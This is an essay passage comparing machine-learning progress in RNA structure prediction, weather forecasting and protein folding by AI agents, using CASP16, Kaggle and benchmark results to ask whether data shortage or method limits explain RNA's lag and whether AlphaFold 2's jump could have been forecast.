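CASP added RNA in 2022. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65 groups took part in the next round. At least one group found an acceptable fold, with a TM-score above 0.45, for 21 of the 36 single-chain targets. Those 21 included all 19 targets with a template, meaning that the PDB already held a structure of similar shape, but only two of the 17 without one. No prediction of a previously unseen natural RNA structure had a TM-score above 0.8.

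The three best groups all relied on human experts. The winner, Vfold, combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold 3. Several groups beat the AlphaFold 3 server, which does not search for RNA templates. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the best deep learning entries were no better than traditional methods, and that both did very poorly without a template. Kretsch and colleagues found no notable improvement over earlier blind tests after accounting for template availability.

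AlphaFold 3 uses a single trained network to predict the structures of both proteins and RNA. Its protein predictions are often about as accurate as experiments, while its RNA predictions are usually poor. Because the network is the same, neither its architecture nor its training compute can explain the difference by itself. Either there is too little RNA data or RNA structure is harder to predict.

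Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a shortage of data is the more likely cause. The PDB reported releasing 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, whereas the whole archive grows by roughly 16,000 structures a year. OpenFold needed about 10,000 varied protein chains to get most of its early accuracy. At 116 a year, collecting that many RNA structures would take about 86 years. Structures of RNA bound to proteins add to the supply, but many of them are ribosomes, which closely resemble one another.

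It is also reasonable to think that RNA structure is harder to predict than protein structure. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* points to RNA's flexible backbone, its many non-standard base pairs and its sensitivity to water and ions. Each column of an RNA alignment also carries less information, at most 2 bits with four possible nucleotides, compared with 4.3 bits with twenty possible amino acids.

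One CASP16 target supports the data explanation. OLE RNA is long and had no template, but its alignment had 235 effective sequences, and several groups predicted its overall fold reasonably well. Published work on its function may also have helped them. In general, groups were good at predicting which bases form the helices but much worse at predicting the contacts that hold the helices together. For R1205, a viral RNA, the closest model had nearly all the Watson–Crick pairs right but none of the six non-standard ones.

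**The Kaggle challenge.** In 2025, organisers took the problem to Kaggle, a site that hosts programming competitions. Lee, He and colleagues (2025), in *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*, describe a contest with over 1,700 teams and 43 unreleased structures. Teams submitted programs, which Kaggle ran on hidden targets, so no expert could step in. The final test used 20 structures that became public only after the entry deadline. Human experts had also attempted ten of these as part of RNA-Puzzles, a long-running blind test:

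| Entry | Main approach | Average score on the ten shared targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vfold | Human experts | 0.507 |
| john | Template search, with a deep network for some targets | 0.491 |
| Eigen | Retrained version of Protenix, an AlphaFold 3 reproduction | 0.425 |
| odat | Template search | 0.418 |

The scores are TM-scores that allow the two structures to be aligned without matching their numbering. With only ten targets, most of the differences between these four entries are not statistically significant. On all 20 targets, the three Kaggle programs significantly outperformed AlphaFold 3.

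The winning entry, john, would have done slightly better without its neural network. It averaged 0.577 on the 20 targets as submitted and 0.593 when the organisers used only its template search. Lee and colleagues later combined the best ideas in one network, RNAPro, which scored 0.640. Templates were RNAPro's most important input, and its accuracy still depended strongly on how closely the target resembled a known structure. They developed RNAPro after the contest, so it needs a blind test.

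Deep learning did have some successes. Eigen's network predicted the fold of R1205 almost perfectly, though no CASP16 entrant had got it right. Another retrained version of Protenix predicted an artificial RNA with no known relatives about as well as the blurry experimental data allowed. Both targets were in the earlier phase of the contest, when a public leaderboard gave teams indirect feedback on their accuracy. The teams working on R1205 also had almost a year more of data than the CASP16 entrants.

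CASP chose varied RNA and DNA targets without known relatives for its 2026 round, partly because new deep learning methods were appearing quickly. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构* that one of these methods, RNAbpFlow, predicted 12 of 14 benchmark targets correctly, compared with eight for AlphaFold 3. RNAbpFlow needs only the RNA's sequence and base pairs. However, fourteen targets is a small sample, and programs that use alignments still have an advantage on large, complicated RNAs.

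Another program, structRFM, uses computed data to compensate for the shortage of structures. According to Zhou (2026), in *中国科研团队发布开源核糖核酸序列基础模型*, its developers trained it on about 21 million RNA sequences, along with computed predictions of which bases pair. Adding its output to a program that predicts three-dimensional structure improved the results.

The first CASP17 results don't show whether such methods have changed the situation. Mao and Yang report that EnsembleFold also came first among automatic servers at predicting protein-nucleic acid complexes, and first at judging the accuracy of nucleic acid models, but again they give no scores.

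### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting has the data that RNA structure prediction lacks, and machine learning has done much better there. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather records at six-hour intervals, or about 57,000 snapshots of around 235 million values each. It beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

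Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for AlphaFold 2, that is about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, only three times AlphaFold 2's final run.

However, producing GraphCast's training data had already taken a great deal of compute. The data come from a reanalysis, in which a conventional physics model fills the gaps between observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations. Compute had been improving those models for decades. A FLOP count for GraphCast's training run leaves out all of this earlier work, much as a FLOP count for AlphaFold 2's training leaves out the experiments behind the PDB.

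Weather forecasting also has a built-in blind test, because nobody knows tomorrow's weather. The field therefore had all the main advantages that protein researchers had, with physics instead of evolution as the extra source of information.

### What general AI agents can do

Scientists might use general AI agents instead of building a new AlphaFold for each field. Zheng tested this in Dream-Folding-Bench, released in December 2026, by giving 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the CASP16 targets and a fixed amount of time. The agents could write any code but could not use other neural networks, including AlphaFold.

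The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search sequence and structure databases. That usually means the right overall topology, by the rough guide given earlier. The best CASP team had a median of about 60 in 2002, on different targets and with much smaller databases. Without databases, Fable 5.2 averaged 24.1, only slightly better than a random model. The CASP16 structures had been public for some time, so the low score suggests Fable 5.2 had not memorised many of them.

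With access to databases, the agents nearly matched AlphaFold 3 on proteins with close templates, but averaged less than half its score on proteins for which a template search found nothing. So they did well at roughly the task CASP entrants could already do in the 1990s, and badly at free modelling.

The agents could not use confidence scores like AlphaFold's to choose between two attempts at the same protein, and Rosetta's energy function and a traditional force field were barely better than guessing.

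Fable 5.2's poor score without databases is striking because the model has learned a lot about protein sequences. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) tested how well language models predict the next amino acid from the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time, compared with 9% when the sequences were shuffled. This 45-point gap was larger than that of any open protein language model in the test, the best of which had a gap of 33 points. Fable 5.2 also did better on larger protein families, as expected of a model trained on sequence databases.

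This fits Ouyang's argument in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that general models fold proteins by drawing on what they have memorised. It also suggests that knowing sequences is not enough to place the atoms. ESMFold2 and SimpleFold use a separate trained network for that step, whereas Zheng's agents had to do it with code they wrote themselves.

Agents already do better at protein design when they can use specialised programs. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets and produced at least one working design for 14 of them. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, attributes this success to Claude's skill at running existing tools, including ESMFold and Protenix. He notes that the work took 12,500 hours on H100 GPUs,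 and that Anthropic's prompt contained about 30,000 tokens of detailed advice on running such a project.

OpenAI's models seem to need less help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding for five targets. Tu found almost no knowledge of little-studied sequences in GPT-6 Astra, so large-scale memorisation of sequence databases probably doesn't explain the results. But design is more forgiving than prediction, for the reasons given earlier.

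For now, agents make specialised methods easier to use and faster to run, but don't replace them. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model took under four weeks to make more than 30 specialised programs run about four times faster on average. If agents can also invent better networks, they may shorten the trial and error that probably used much of DeepMind's compute. They would still need structures to train those networks on, and there are few for RNA.

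### Could anyone have predicted the jump?

The best-documented forecast is AlQuraishi's. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, written in December 2018, he extrapolated the recent trend in free-modelling scores, including the first AlphaFold's result. If the trend continued, the average GDT_TS would reach about 85 in two more rounds, or four years, and he would then consider the problem solved for overall topology.

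He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. New structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, so waiting for more data would not help. He thought people had left the conference a bit too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. The obvious next step was to combine Xu's predicted distances with the Zhang group's stronger folding program, which he guessed would bring about half a CASP round's progress.

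AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87.0 on free-modelling targets in the next round. AlQuraishi was right that progress needed new ideas, but he underestimated how quickly one team could find them.

A forecast based on compute would have done worse. Suppose someone in 2018 had known both how much compute AlphaFold 2 would use and the slope that Thompson's group later fitted, 6.69 points for each tenfold increase. By the rough estimates given earlier, AlphaFold 2's final run used about nine times as much compute as the first AlphaFold's training, which gives

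6.69 × log₁₀(9) ≈ 6.4 points

The median over all targets would then have risen from 68.5 to about 75, but it rose to 92.4. On that slope, a gain of 24 points would have needed nearly 4,000 times as much compute. This forecaster also has an unfair advantage, because AlphaFold 2 was one of the five programs used to fit the slope.

The amount of compute companies could afford would not have predicted the date of AlphaFold 2 either. GPT-3's training run in the same year was much larger, so the cost of compute was not what delayed AlphaFold 2.

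Checking the data would have been more useful. OpenFold's results with small training sets suggest that the PDB held enough structures to train a fairly good network long before anyone knew how to build one, and some well-studied families already had enough sequences. A forecaster could have seen that a jump was becoming possible, but not whether it would take two years or fifteen.

One success is weak evidence for a general rule, especially when people study it because it succeeded. RNA offers a second test. If the shortage of structures is the main obstacle, RNA predictions without templates should stay poor until researchers solve many more structures or find a substitute, such as the self-training and synthetic data that Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest. If a new network instead reaches protein-like accuracy in the next round or two with roughly today's data, then forecasters who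 generalize from the protein case are overestimating how much data matters and underestimating how fast methods can improve.
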